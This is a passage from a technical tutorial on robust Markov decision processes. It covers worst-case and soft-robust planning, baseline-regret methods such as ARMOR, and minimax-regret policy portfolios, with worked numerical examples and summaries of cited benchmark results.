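When the set of models is convex and rectangular, it does not matter whether the planner or the adversary chooses first. The best worst-case return equals the lowest return the adversary could force on a planner who knew the model. The robust policy is therefore optimal in the ordinary sense for at least one plausible model, and the robust planner acts as if that model were true, even if the data make it unlikely.

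### The inner step and the cost of a larger radius

Most of the computation goes into finding the plausible transition probabilities that minimize expected value. For example, suppose an action leads to next states worth 10, 6 and 0 with nominal probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Ignoring discounting and the immediate reward, its nominal expected value is $5+1.8=6.8$. If the plausible set is an L1 ball of radius 0.4 around the nominal probabilities, the adversary can move at most 0.2 of probability, because each move changes two entries. The most harmful choice is to move all 0.2 from the best state to the worst, which gives probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 and an expected value of $3+1.8=4.8$.

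The same procedure works for any number of next states. The planner sorts them by value, adds half the radius to the probability of the worst state, and subtracts the same amount from the best. If the best state's probability reaches zero, the planner subtracts the remainder from the next best, and so on.

Now suppose a second action is worth 5.5 for certain. A planner that uses the nominal model takes the risky action, while the robust planner takes the sure one, because 5.5 is more than the risky action's worst-case value of 4.8. Compared with the risky action, the sure one loses 1.3 if the nominal model is right and gains 0.7 if the worst model is right.

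The risky action's worst-case value is $6.8-5e$ for a radius $e$ between 0 and 1. At $e=1$ the best state has no probability left, so the adversary starts taking it from the middle state. The value then falls by only 3 per unit of radius and reaches zero at $e=1.6$.

| Radius | Worst value of the risky action | Robust choice | Loss if the nominal model is right | Gain if the worst model is right |
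|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8 | Risky | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 5.8 | Risky | 0 | 0 |
| 0.26 | 5.5 | Either | 0 or 1.3 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 5.3 | Sure | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 4.8 | Sure | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 1.0 | 1.8 | Sure | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| 1.6 | 0 | Sure | 1.3 | 5.5 |

The choice switches at a radius of 0.26. At that point the loss under the nominal model jumps from 0 to 1.3 and stays there, while the protection grows gradually from zero. Just above 0.26, the planner therefore takes the full loss for almost no protection. In a problem with many states, each state has its own switching points, so a slightly larger radius may change nothing or change several actions at once.

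Under the L1 formula from the previous section, the radius for a single action with three next states falls to 0.26 after about 150 observations at 95 per cent confidence. With fewer observations, the robust planner takes the sure action even if the observed frequencies exactly match the true probabilities.

Weighted L1 balls need a different procedure. Suppose changes to the probability of the best state count three times as much toward the budget as changes to the other two. Moving probability from the best state to the worst now lowers the value by 2.5 per unit of budget, and moving it from the middle state to the worst lowers it by 3, so the adversary starts with the middle state. *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2020) gives an algorithm that starts at radius zero and follows the worst distribution as the radius grows, much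 as the table does.

Their method takes time roughly proportional to the number of states and actions. The alternative, a general linear-programming solver, must solve one linear program for every state-action pair in each round, each with as many variables as there are states, according to *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023). In the worst case, the time to solve each program grows with about the fourth power of the number of states, so doubling the states can make it take about sixteen times as long.

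### Why some sets require randomised policies

In one of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One leads to a good state with probability $p$ and the other with probability $1-p$, where $p$ can be anything from 0 to 1. Otherwise the agent reaches a bad state, and from either state it returns to the start. If the agent always takes the same action, in the worst case it never reaches the good state, but if it flips a coin for each choice, it reaches the good state with probability $1/2$ each time, whatever $p$ is.

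This set is s-rectangular because $p$ links the two actions within one state. In an (s,a)-rectangular set, the adversary could set both success probabilities to zero, so choosing an action by coin flip would not help.

For an s-rectangular set, the planner chooses a probability $d_a$ for each action and solves

$$v(s)=\max_{d}\;\min_{p\in\mathcal P_s}\;\sum_a d_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p_a(s')\,v(s')\Big].$$

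If the set is (s,a)-rectangular, the minimum can move inside the sum over actions. Each action then has a fixed worst value, and an average of these values cannot exceed the largest, so the agent never needs to mix actions. If the set links actions, the adversary must choose a single model against the whole mixture, and the model that is worst for one action may be good for another. Ho and colleagues describe the (s,a)-rectangular adversary as observing the agent's action before choosing a model, and the s-rectangular adversary as knowing only the policy.

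An even simpler planning method, which alternates between finding the worst model for the current policy and the best policy for that model, fails on this example. Starting from the first action, the worst model has $p=0$, which makes the second action best. The worst model for that action has $p=1$, which makes the first action best again, so the method cycles forever. Ho and colleagues' partial policy iteration avoids such cycles by computing every new policy against an adversary that can respond to it. It evaluates each policy only approximately, with increasing accuracy, and converges at least as fast as the guaranteed rate of robust value iteration.

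Randomisation can also make a planner less cautious. Suppose the state in the worked example offers the sure 5.5 and two risky actions, both with the same nominal probabilities and next-state values. If each risky action has its own radius of 0.4, both have a worst-case value of 4.8, so the planner takes the sure action. Now suppose the adversary has a single budget of 0.4 for the two risky actions together. If the planner always takes the same risky action, the adversary uses the whole budget on it and the worst-case value is again 4.8. If the planner instead chooses between them with equal probability, a change to either action matters only half the time. The worst-case value is then 5.8, so the robust planner prefers this mixture to the sure 5.5.

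This benefit depends on setting the budget correctly. If both estimates could be wrong by 0.4 at the same time, the shared budget should be 0.8. The mixture is then worth 4.8 in the worst case, and the sure action is again the better choice.

In *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026) solve such problems by searching for the lowest value to which the adversary can hold the agent. For each candidate value, they compute how much of the budget the adversary needs to bring every action down to that value. Here each risky action needs $(6.8-\beta)/5$ to reach a value of $\beta$, and these two amounts add up to 0.4 at $\beta=5.8$. They report that their algorithms are several orders of magnitude faster than commercial solvers and often only a logarithmic factor slower than algorithms for ordinary Markov decision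 processes.

Memory can help too if the set is not convex. If $p$ in Grand-Clément's example must be exactly 0 or 1, an agent can choose its first action by a coin flip, infer $p$ from the result of that action and choose correctly from then on. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a reward of 1 for each visit to the good state, its worst-case return is 4.29, compared with 2.37 for flipping a coin every time. If $p$ can also take any value in between, memory no longer helps, because at $p=1/2$ the actions are equally good and the agent has nothing useful to learn. For closed convex s-rectangular sets, there is always an optimal policy without memory.

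### Approximations for large problems

A robot's state may consist of dozens of positions and speeds, so researchers cannot store a value for every state. They instead represent the policy and its values with neural networks and approximate the adversary.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters in the direction that raises its return fastest. A robust version estimates the worst model for the current policy, takes a step that improves the return under that model, and repeats. In *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe an early method that inserted worst-case values into the ordinary gradient formula but ignored how the worst model changes with the policy, so its steps were not true gradients and had no convergence guarantee.

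A penalty can sometimes replace the adversary. For a small L1 radius $e$, the worst expected value equals the nominal one minus $e/2$ times the gap between the best and worst next-state values. In the worked example, this gives the exact answer, $6.8-0.2\times10=4.8$. At a radius of 1.2, it gives 0.8 instead of the correct 1.2, because the formula removes 0.6 of probability from the best next state, which has only 0.5.

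Ho and colleagues make a similar objection to a 2021 method by Derman and others, which turns an s-rectangular problem into an ordinary one with penalties. The method is almost as fast as ordinary planning, but its worst case may include probabilities that are negative or do not add up to 1, so the policy can be too cautious. It also requires a set whose size shrinks with the square root of the number of states.

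Many problems also limit the policy, for example by capping the damage a robot may cause even under the worst model. The usual approach adds a penalty for breaking the limit and adjusts the penalty's weight. In ordinary constrained problems, under mild conditions, some weight gives the same optimal value as the limit itself. Ma and colleagues construct a problem with two states and two actions in which no weight achieves this. The worst model for the reward and the worst model for the limit can differ, and the attainable combinations of the two worst cases need not form a convex set. Penalty methods may therefore miss the best permitted policy. Ma and colleagues propose a method without penalty weights that improves the reward while the policy meets every limit and otherwise reduces the violation of a limit the policy breaks.

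Planners often represent the plausible set with an ensemble of neural networks, all trained on the same data and each treated as a plausible model. The networks tend to make similar predictions where data are plentiful, which leaves the adversary little choice, but their predictions spread out elsewhere. An ensemble does not protect against an error that all its networks share.

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty*, use an ensemble to learn from recorded data alone. Whenever their algorithm, RRPI, updates a value, it uses the ensemble member that gives the lowest result. It also subtracts $\alpha\log(\pi/\mu)$ from each reward, where $\mu$ is a reference policy. If $Q(s,a)$ is the resulting worst-case value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, the best policy is

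$$\pi(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\mu(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}.$$

After each round, the new policy becomes the reference. The reference therefore only limits the size of each update, and is not a trusted policy in the sense of the first section. If two actions have fixed worst-case values of 5.5 and 4.8 and start with equal probabilities, then with $\alpha=1$ the better action has probability 0.67 after one round and 0.97 after five. With a fixed reference it would stay at 0.67. Lin and colleagues prove that if the algorithm solves each round exactly, the worst-case return never falls and the policies converge to a robust one.

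They tested RRPI on D4RL, a standard collection of recorded movements of simulated robots, with four random seeds per dataset. A random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. The table compares RRPI with PMDB, a percentile-based method, and RAMBO, which trains its transition model to lower the policy's return.

| Data | RRPI | PMDB | RAMBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, expert | 90.7 | 105.7 | 79.3 |
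| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 74.4 | 71.7 | 68.7 |
| Hopper, medium | 109.4 | 106.8 | 87.0 |
| Hopper, expert | 114.8 | 111.7 | 50.0 |
| Average of six HalfCheetah datasets | 77.5 | 81.6 | 74.6 |
| Average of six Hopper datasets | 97.7 | 96.4 | 75.9 |

RRPI scored highest of the eight methods on four of these twelve datasets. Its scores varied little between seeds, with standard deviations of at most 1.7, while RAMBO's reached 20.5. On average it did not beat PMDB, which is less strict than planning for the worst member. The scores measure return in the environment that produced the data, so they show how well a method copes with estimation error but not how robust it is to a changed environment.

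Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026), in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested changed environments. Their method leaves training unchanged and adds an adversary when the agent acts. At each step, the agent simulates possible action sequences with its learned model. After every simulated step, the adversary shifts the predicted state within a fixed radius in the direction that lowers the state's estimated value. A simulation stops early if the ensemble members disagree too much. The agent chooses its action based on the results. Because the adversary is not part of training, an operator can choose the radius after training and change it later.

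The experiments used Reacher (a simulated arm) and Hopper (a one-legged robot), with five training seeds and twenty test episodes for each trained policy. Herremans and colleagues changed the arm's damping and gear ratio, and the hopper's body mass and friction. In every case, return fell less with the method than with the original policy. On Reacher, planning ahead without an adversary produced part of the improvement, while in other tests the adversary was often the only source of improvement. In a Reacher test without the early stopping, the method did worse than the original policy because the agent exploited errors in its model.

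On Hopper, radii from 0.045 to 0.075 worked about equally well, but performance declined at 0.12. No theorem covers the method when it looks more than one step ahead. The adversary lowers the value the agent learned under the nominal model, because the worst-case value is unknown without retraining. Herremans and colleagues argue that the two values often coincide in practice, since a state from which the robot is certain to fall is bad under both.

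### Less caution within the max-min approach

The max-min objective ignores every model except the worst. Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020), in *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, start from a posterior over models and maximise a weighted sum:

$$(1-w)\times\text{mean return}+w\times\text{mean return over the worst models}.$$

The worst models are a fixed share of the posterior, for example the worst 5 per cent. The weight $w$ sets how much they count in planning and is unrelated to the mixing weight $\lambda$.

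For the machine with four speeds, suppose model A has probability 0.8 and model B 0.2, and the planner counts the worst 20 per cent. Among the fixed speeds, full speed is best when $w$ is below 0.41, brisk from 0.41 to 0.63, standard from 0.63 to 0.88, and slow above 0.88. The ordinary max-min planner always chooses slow, however improbable model B is.

The soft-robust objective is still a worst case, but the adversary now chooses the models' weights within limits. In this example, the adversary can raise the probability of model B from 0.2 to at most $0.2+0.8w$. With $w=0.5$, that limit is 0.6, and the operator runs the machine at brisk speed.

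The drawback is that finding the best policy is NP-hard. The same policy is used for every model in the posterior, and no single Bellman equation describes its average return across them. The best policy may also have to be random or depend on the past. Earlier soft-robust methods stayed tractable by averaging or reweighting the transition probabilities at each step, which in some cases amounts to assuming that the model changes at random every period. Lobo and colleagues keep the model fixed, so the agent can learn about it while acting. They give an exact algorithm for small problems and an approximate one based on robust Markov decision processes.

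Keeping the model fixed also removes the optimiser's curse described in the first section. If the prior is right and $w=0$, the planner's computed return equals the true return on average. For larger $w$, the true return is on average at least as high as the computed one. In a test with five states, three actions and 100 recorded transitions, planning with the observed frequencies consistently overestimated the return. Averaging the transition probabilities reduced the overestimate slightly, and averaging the returns eliminated it.

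In *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025) choose among the policies that share the best worst-case guarantee. One policy strictly dominates another if it does at least as well in every plausible model and better in at least one. A policy is best-effort if no other policy strictly dominates it. They look for a policy that is both robust and best-effort, and prove that one always exists for the s-rectangular sets they study.

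In their example, an agent starts in a state without reward and tries to reach one that gives a reward of 1 per period. One action succeeds with probability $\xi$ per attempt and the other with probability $2\xi$, where $\xi$ lies between 0 and 0.5. In the worst case, $\xi=0$, every policy has a return of zero, so all policies are equally robust and robust value iteration may output any of them. At $\xi=0.25$ and $\gamma=0.9$, always taking the second action has a return of 4.50, compared with 2.90 for always taking the first. The second action is better for every $\xi$ above zero, and only the policy that always takes it is best-effort.

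Such ties are likely when the plausible set is very large. At an L1 radius of 2, the adversary can make every action lead to the worst next state with certainty, so differences between the nominal probabilities no longer affect the worst-case values. Breaking the ties adds little computation to robust value iteration and does not reduce the worst-case return.

The method has no effect when the worst cases differ even slightly. The machine's slow speed has a slightly better worst case than its standard speed, so a best-effort planner still runs the machine slowly.

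## Comparing with the reference policy inside each model

A planner who has found a robust policy must still decide whether to replace the current policy with it. The common test from the first section compares the new policy's worst return with the reference policy's best. This test is safe, but it can reject a policy that is better in every plausible model, because it evaluates the two policies in different models. The planner can instead compute the difference between a policy's return and the reference policy's in each model, and choose the policy whose smallest difference is largest. This corrects the flaw but makes planning much harder, and the result depends heavily on the reference policy.

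### The accept-or-reject test

The planner computes the robust policy $\pi_0$ and adopts it only if

$$\min_{P\in\mathcal P}R(\pi_0,P)\;>\;\max_{P\in\mathcal P}R(\pi_{\text{ref}},P).$$

Otherwise the reference stays in use. If the true model is in the set, the new policy's true return is at least the left-hand side and the reference's is at most the right-hand side, so any policy that passes is better than the reference.

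Petrik and colleagues give a two-state example in which the test fails. The model is exact in the first state and uncertain in the second. The reference policy takes a slightly inferior action in the first state and the best action in the second, and returns 10 or $-10$ depending on which model is true. The optimal policy differs only in the first state and returns 11 or $-9$. It is better by 1 in both models, but the test compares $-9$ with 10 and keeps the reference.

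The test also rejects larger gains. Suppose the uncertain state adds either 10 or $-10$ to the return of both policies, and the new policy gains $g$ in the first state. The test accepts the new policy only if $g-10>10$, so it rejects any guaranteed gain of 20 or less. If the uncertainty comes from limited data, accepting gains slightly above 1 means reducing the gap between the best and worst cases from 20 to 1, which takes about 400 times as much data.

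The test gives the same answer as comparing inside each model if the set is (s,a)-rectangular and the two policies share no uncertain transitions, because some model in the set then combines the worst case for the new policy with the best case for the reference. For the machine from the first section, suppose the breakdown risks at standard and brisk speed can vary independently between their values in models A and B. Brisk speed could then return 8.11 while standard speed returns 13.79, so switching to brisk could lower the return by 5.68. If A and B are the only possible models, switching lowers it by at most 1.51. Comparing inside each model therefore helps when the same errors affect both policies, either because the policies use the same transitions or because the set links different ones.

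### Maximising the smallest improvement

Petrik and colleagues replace the test with a single optimisation problem:

$$\pi_S\in\arg\max_\pi\;\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\Big(R(\pi,P)-R(\pi_{\text{ref}},P)\Big).$$

This is the same as minimising the largest baseline regret. The proof that $\pi_S$ cannot do worse than the reference takes two lines. The reference has a difference of zero from itself in every model, so the maximum is at least zero. If the true model $P^*$ is in the set, then

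$$R(\pi_S,P^*)-R(\pi_{\text{ref}},P^*)\;\ge\;\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\Big(R(\pi_S,P)-R(\pi_{\text{ref}},P)\Big)\;\ge\;0 .$$

In the two-state example, the optimal policy has a difference of 1 in both models, so the planner adopts it. In other problems the solution has to choose actions at random, as the next section explains.

A similar argument limits how far $\pi_S$ can fall short of $\pi^*$, the best policy for the true model. In the true model, the advantage of $\pi_S$ over the reference is at least its smallest advantage over the whole set. That is at least the smallest advantage of $\pi^*$, because $\pi_S$ maximises this quantity. The loss of $\pi_S$ is therefore at most the difference between the advantage of $\pi^*$ in the true model and its smallest advantage in the set. This difference cannot exceed the possible error in the return of $\pi^*$ plus the possible error in the return of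 the reference. With the bound on such errors from the section on building the set, the result is

$$R(\pi^*,P^*)-R(\pi_S,P^*)\le\min\Big\{\tfrac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\big(\bar e_{\pi^*}+\bar e_{\text{ref}}\big),\;R(\pi^*,P^*)-R(\pi_{\text{ref}},P^*)\Big\}.$$

The second term is the reference's own loss, which $\pi_S$ cannot exceed.

The bound adds the two errors even if they cancel. In the two-state example, the errors sum to at least 20, while the reference policy's loss is 1 and the actual loss of $\pi_S$ is zero. The accept-or-reject procedure satisfies the same bound, although Petrik and colleagues show that its actual loss can exceed that of $\pi_S$ by any margin. The worst-case bound does not favour the new objective, so the case for it rests on examples and experiments.

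### Why the problem is hard

For one fixed policy and a rectangular set, the adversary can work state by state, moving probability towards next states of low value. When comparing two policies, the same change may lower one policy's return but lower the other's even more, so the adversary has to weigh the effects on both policies across all states together.

Engelen and colleagues give an example with discount factor 1/2. An uncertain transition leads with probability $1-x$ to a state worth 2 and otherwise to a state where the two policies act differently. The first policy returns to the start and tries again, while the second gives up. Their returns are $(1-x)/(1-x/4)$ and $1-x$, so they differ by

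$$(1-x)\cdot\frac{x}{4-x}.$$

The policies do equally well at both ends of the range, where $x$ is 0 or 1, but in between the first is ahead by up to about 0.072, at $x=4-2\sqrt3\approx0.54$. A planner who checked only the two extreme models would wrongly conclude that the policies always have equal returns. For a single policy and a rectangular L1 set, checking extreme models is enough.

Petrik and colleagues state that the optimisation problem is NP-hard even for (s,a)-rectangular sets, as is finding the worst model for a given policy. Engelen and colleagues point out that the 2016 proof restricted the policies, and they prove the result without that restriction. In their construction, the adversary's choices set the variables in a logical formula to true or false, with a separate copy of a variable for each place it appears. One policy checks that every clause is true, and the other checks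 that all copies of a variable agree. The difference between the two policies' returns reaches its largest possible value only if the formula has a consistent solution, so an efficient method for finding the worst model would also solve such formulas efficiently.

### Treating the reference's transitions as known

To make the problem tractable, Petrik and colleagues set the radius to zero for every action the reference policy takes and leave it unchanged for the others. The reference policy then has the same return in every remaining model. Subtracting this constant does not change which policy is best, so the planner can solve an ordinary robust Markov decision process.

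They give two reasons for this approximation. The reference policy often collected the data, so the estimates for its actions should be accurate, and errors in those estimates often affect both policies in similar ways. But the smaller set may no longer contain the true model, and then the two-line proof does not apply.

The approximation can fail in states that the reference seldom visits. Suppose the reference follows a route that is certain to be worth 5. Another action leads to a state that the reference never reaches, where the reference's action has a nominal value of 6 but might be worth 0. The approximation treats 6 as certain because it comes from the reference's action, so the planner takes the new route and may lose 5. With the exact objective, the planner would keep the old route. Zero radii are reasonable only where the data contain many examples of the reference's action, and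 later methods decide this by counting observations.

Petrik and colleagues tested the approximation on two problems. The first was a grid representing customers of an online service, with the stage of their interaction on one axis and their satisfaction on the other. The reference was the best policy that ignored satisfaction. With few samples, the policy optimised for the nominal model could do much worse than the reference. The approximation reliably improved on the reference and clearly outperformed the accept-or-reject procedure. These results were averages over 40 runs. A uniform random policy collected the data, so every action had a chance to appear, and the experiment did not test the weak point described above.

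The second problem was to trade energy with a battery while prices changed at random. The battery's behaviour was known, so the planner had to estimate only the transitions between ten price levels instead of a separate model for each of about a thousand state-action pairs. The reference policy was based on a simplified problem with three price levels. The approximation gave the best average results over five runs for most sample sizes.

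In this problem, a wrong price forecast affects both policies, so it makes sense to compare them inside each model. But the approximation treats the next price as known if the operator trades as the reference would and as uncertain after any other trade, even though trades do not influence prices. This in effect penalises departures from the reference, and the penalty may explain part of the approximation's success.

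### ARMOR: learned models and references outside the data

Many guarantees in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns only from recorded data, compare the new policy with the behaviour policy. This is of little use if a robot's recorded movements come from tasks other than the one it must now perform. Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, allow any reference policy, including one whose actions never appear in the data. Their method, ARMOR, solves

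$$\hat\pi\in\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\min_{M\in\mathcal M_\alpha}\Big(R(\pi,M)-R(\pi_{\text{ref}},M)\Big).$$

Here $\Pi$ is the class of policies the learner can represent, and each model $M$ predicts both transitions and rewards. The set $\mathcal M_\alpha$ contains the models whose fit to the data is within $\alpha$ of the best, where fit combines the likelihood of the observed transitions with the squared errors in predicted rewards. Optimising the worst-case difference from a reference is called relative pessimism, while the ordinary max-min objective is called absolute pessimism.

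In the ARMOR paper's toy example, an agent starts in the middle of a row of five cells. The left end gives a reward of 0.1 and the right end a reward of 1. The policy that collected the data always went left, while the reference policy always goes right. Suppose the data are consistent with any reward from 0 to 1 at the right end, and ignore discounting. The ordinary max-min planner goes left, because 0.1 is certain and the right end might give 0. ARMOR instead compares each policy with the reference inside each model. Going left could earn 0.9 less than the reference, while copying the reference earns the same as it in every model. ARMOR therefore goes right and gets the reward of 1.

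If the right end were worth nothing, the data would look the same and ARMOR would still go right, giving up a sure 0.1. Its guarantee would still hold, because the reference would also get nothing. Where the data contain no information, the method relies entirely on the reference, so a poor reference leads to a poor result.

Two theorems describe what the method guarantees. Both assume that the true model belongs to the finite class $\mathcal M$ of models under consideration. According to the first, if $\alpha$ is set to a suitable multiple of $\log(|\mathcal M|/\delta)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the learned policy falls short of any other policy $\pi^\dagger$ in $\Pi$ by at most a constant times

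$$\Big(\sqrt{C(\pi^\dagger)}+\sqrt{C(\pi_{\text{ref}})}\Big)\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\mathcal M|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of recorded transitions and $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return.

The coefficient $C(\pi)$ measures how poorly the data cover the policy $\pi$. It is the largest factor by which a model's average squared error along the policy's path can exceed its average squared error on the data. The behaviour policy has a coefficient of 1. If a policy spends half its time on a transition that makes up 1 per cent of the data, its coefficient can be as high as 50, which makes its term in the bound about seven times larger. The number of models has much less influence, since going from a million models to a trillion increases the bound by 35 per cent when $\delta=0.05$.

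Like the bound of Petrik and colleagues, this one has one error term for the competing policy and one for the reference. An ordinary max-min planner does not have the second term, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives a guarantee for it that depends only on how well the data cover the competing policy. If the data do not cover the reference, $C(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ can be infinite, and ARMOR's first theorem gives no useful bound.

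The second theorem requires no coverage. If $\Pi$ includes the reference and $\alpha$ is at least the threshold in the first theorem, the learned policy is at least as good as the reference with probability at least $1-\delta$. The proof is the same two-line argument as before. A larger $\alpha$ adds models to the set and makes improvements harder to find, but the guarantee still holds. This matters in offline learning, where an operator cannot tune $\alpha$ by trying policies in the real environment.

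For large problems, Bhardwaj and colleagues represent the policy, the model and the value estimates with neural networks and replace the limit on the model's fit with penalties. The guarantee requires an adversary that can find the worst model, which this version cannot ensure. They tested this version on 14 D4RL datasets, six of simulated walking robots and eight of a robotic hand. The reference was a policy trained to imitate expert demonstrations, so it often took actions that the datasets did not contain. The learner output a correction to the reference's action.

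The learned policy was no worse than the reference on all 14 datasets and strictly better on five. Bhardwaj and colleagues counted a policy as no worse if its confidence interval overlapped the reference's, a lenient criterion that a moderate decline could pass. Keeping the reference unchanged would also have passed on all 14, so the five strict improvements are better evidence that the method does more than copy the reference. Some of the clearest gains came on the hand's hammer, door and relocation tasks, where ARMOR without the expert reference had scored only between $-0.1$ and 6.3 on a scale where an expert scores 100.

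As a general offline method, ARMOR was competitive in 2023, but later methods have overtaken some of its scores. It scored 101.4 on the medium Hopper data and 50.5 on the medium-replay HalfCheetah data, while RRPI, the 2026 method from the previous section, scored 109.4 and 74.4. RRPI does not, however, protect a policy already in use. Training the model adversarially may also matter less than ARMOR's design suggests. A version without this training scored 100.4 on the medium Hopper data, although its results were less stable on more varied datasets. That version still used adversarial value estimates, which may explain why it did so well.

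In their 2025 survey, Jiang and Xie describe a persistent gap between theory and practice for these methods. Problems in which two networks optimise against each other are difficult to tune. ARMOR's predecessor compared the learner with the behaviour policy, and a neural-network version of it relies on ordinary step-by-step value updates, which break the theoretical guarantee. Jiang and Xie list efficient learning with a separately specified class of policies, the usual setting in robotics, as an open problem.

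### References that cannot be improved on

Bhardwaj and colleagues show that rerunning ARMOR with its previous result as the reference achieves nothing unless the set of models changes. After the first run, no policy is strictly better than the result in every plausible model, so the second run can return the same policy. They call such a policy a fixed point.

The optimal policy $\pi_M$ of any plausible model $M$ is also a fixed point. No policy does better than $\pi_M$ in $M$, so every policy's smallest improvement over $\pi_M$ across the plausible models is at most zero, and keeping $\pi_M$ achieves zero. This holds even if $M$ is the most optimistic model in the set and fits the data barely well enough to be included.

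For the machine with models A and B, full speed is optimal in A and slow speed in B, so both are fixed points. Standard and brisk speed are also fixed points, because no other speed or random mixture of speeds is better in both models. An operator who starts at any of the four speeds will keep it. The method can improve on a reference only if the reference does something that is a mistake in every plausible model, such as taking the inferior action in the two-state example.

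The operator can do better only with data that rule out some of the models. If the data rule out model B, full speed becomes the best choice whatever the reference policy was.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also prove a general result that relates the main objectives to each other. A policy is a fixed point if and only if it maximises

$$\min_{M\in\mathcal M'}\Big(R(\pi,M)-b(M)\Big)$$

for some subset $\mathcal M'$ of the plausible models and some benchmark $b(M)$. If $b$ is zero and $\mathcal M'$ contains every plausible model, this is the ordinary worst-case return. If $b(M)$ is the reference's return in $M$, it is the objective of Petrik and colleagues, and if $b(M)$ is the highest return that any policy achieves in $M$, it is minimax regret. Choosing the reference therefore means choosing what the planner optimises, so it needs the same justification as a choice of objective.

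### Minimax regret

Minimax regret does not need a reference policy, because it compares the policy with the best policy for each model. Jiang and Xie use two actions with the same largest regret to illustrate how this differs from worst-case return. Suppose the first action's reward lies between 4 and 6, the second's lies between 2 and 8, and the two rewards can vary independently.

| Choice | Worst return | Largest regret | Largest loss against the first action | Largest loss against the second action |
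|---|---|---|---|---|
| First action | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Second action | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Either, with equal probability | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The max-min planner chooses the first action. The planner that minimises the largest regret chooses each action with equal probability, which halves that regret because either action could be the wrong one. A planner with a reference policy keeps to that policy, whichever action it takes.

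These goals coincide if the agent can explore the environment until it knows the true model, because a policy with the highest return then also has zero regret. With a fixed dataset, some uncertainty remains, so the planner has to choose between them. Bhardwaj and colleagues warn against judging a method by a goal it was not designed for. They cite a 2021 result by Xiao and others that optimistic, neutral and pessimistic ways of choosing from recorded data are equally good when judged by minimax regret. Those methods were optimistic or pessimistic about return, so the result does not show that pessimism is useless for improving worst-case return.

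The policy that minimizes the maximum regret can also do worse than the reference policy, as brisk speed does in model B of the machine example.

Minimax regret is also hard to compute. In *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) prove that the problem is NP-hard for deterministic policies, even with a finite list of models. Like Engelen and colleagues, they start from a logical formula, but here the policy chooses the true or false values. Each clause has its own model, with a reward of 1 if the policy's choices satisfy that clause. In any one model, some policy earns the reward, so a policy with zero regret in all models must satisfy every clause. Finding such a policy means solving the formula.

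The KAPS algorithm eliminates groups of policies by proving that none of them can beat the best policy found so far. Within five minutes, it found a provably optimal policy in 9 of 13 test problems, compared with 3 for an earlier exact method. In a disaster-rescue problem with 12 possible layouts, it reduced the largest regret to 0.34, while the best of the other methods reached 0.49. In five of the 13 problems, a simple method did equally well by computing the optimal policy for each model separately and keeping the one whose largest regret across the models was smallest. KAPS considers only deterministic policies, so a randomised policy might have lower regret in some of these problems.

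### Preparing several policies

A planner who does not have to settle on one policy in advance may prepare a portfolio $\Pi_k$ of $k$ policies and choose among them later. Its largest regret is

$$\max_{P\in\mathcal P}\Big(\max_{\pi'}R(\pi',P)-\max_{\pi\in\Pi_k}R(\pi,P)\Big).$$

In the actuator example from the first section, three calibrations cut the worst-case regret from 1/4 to 1/16, and Engelen and colleagues reduce it to 1/64 with five evenly spaced ones. Better placement achieves the same regret with fewer calibrations. Two are enough for 1/16 if they are at 1/4 and 3/4, because the true slip is then never more than 1/4 from the nearest one. Four are enough for 1/64 if they are at 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8.

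Lutz and colleagues also found that the second policy helps most. It eliminated the regret in a power-management problem and in a small grid with an uncertain layout of holes, and reduced it substantially in their other problems. They assume that an inspection reveals the true model before the agent starts. For example, a rescue team could survey the area and then choose one of the plans it has practised.

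Engelen and colleagues built portfolios of policies for cooling a data centre and for flying a drone in uncertain wind. They divided the range of the unknown parameters into 100 cells, computed the optimal policy for the middle of each cell, grouped policies with similar regret across the cells and kept one from each group. In the data centre, the largest regret they found fell from 14.28 with one policy to 3.86 with two and 0.80 with ten. In the largest drone problem, it fell from 0.126 to 0.017 and 0.003 for the same portfolio sizes. The single policies were already close to optimal, since their regret was small relative to the bounds on the return, which were 2,080 for the data centre and 100 for the drone. The true largest regret may be somewhat higher, because these figures come from samples of the possible models.

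If no inspection is possible, the agent can find the best policy in the portfolio by trying each of them. In the data centre with ten policies, the method that Engelen and colleagues used had identified the best one in only about half of the runs after 10,000 trials, though the policy it recommended had almost the same return as the best one. However, the regret formula does not account for the trials themselves, and 10,000 trials are feasible in a simulator but not for a rescue team. Larger portfolios make identification slower, which is another reason to keep only a few policies.

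### Choosing an objective

Worst-case return suits tasks with a fixed minimum, such as keeping a patient's blood pressure above a dangerous level. A new policy that falls below that minimum is unacceptable even if the old policy would have done so too. With rectangular sets, worst-case return is also the only one of these objectives that planners can usually optimise exactly in large problems.

Baseline regret suits an operator who must justify replacing a policy that already works. The operator is not to blame if the environment is difficult for every policy, but would find it hard to defend a loss that the old policy would have avoided. The reference should be a policy that someone would run, because the new policy may be no better than the reference.

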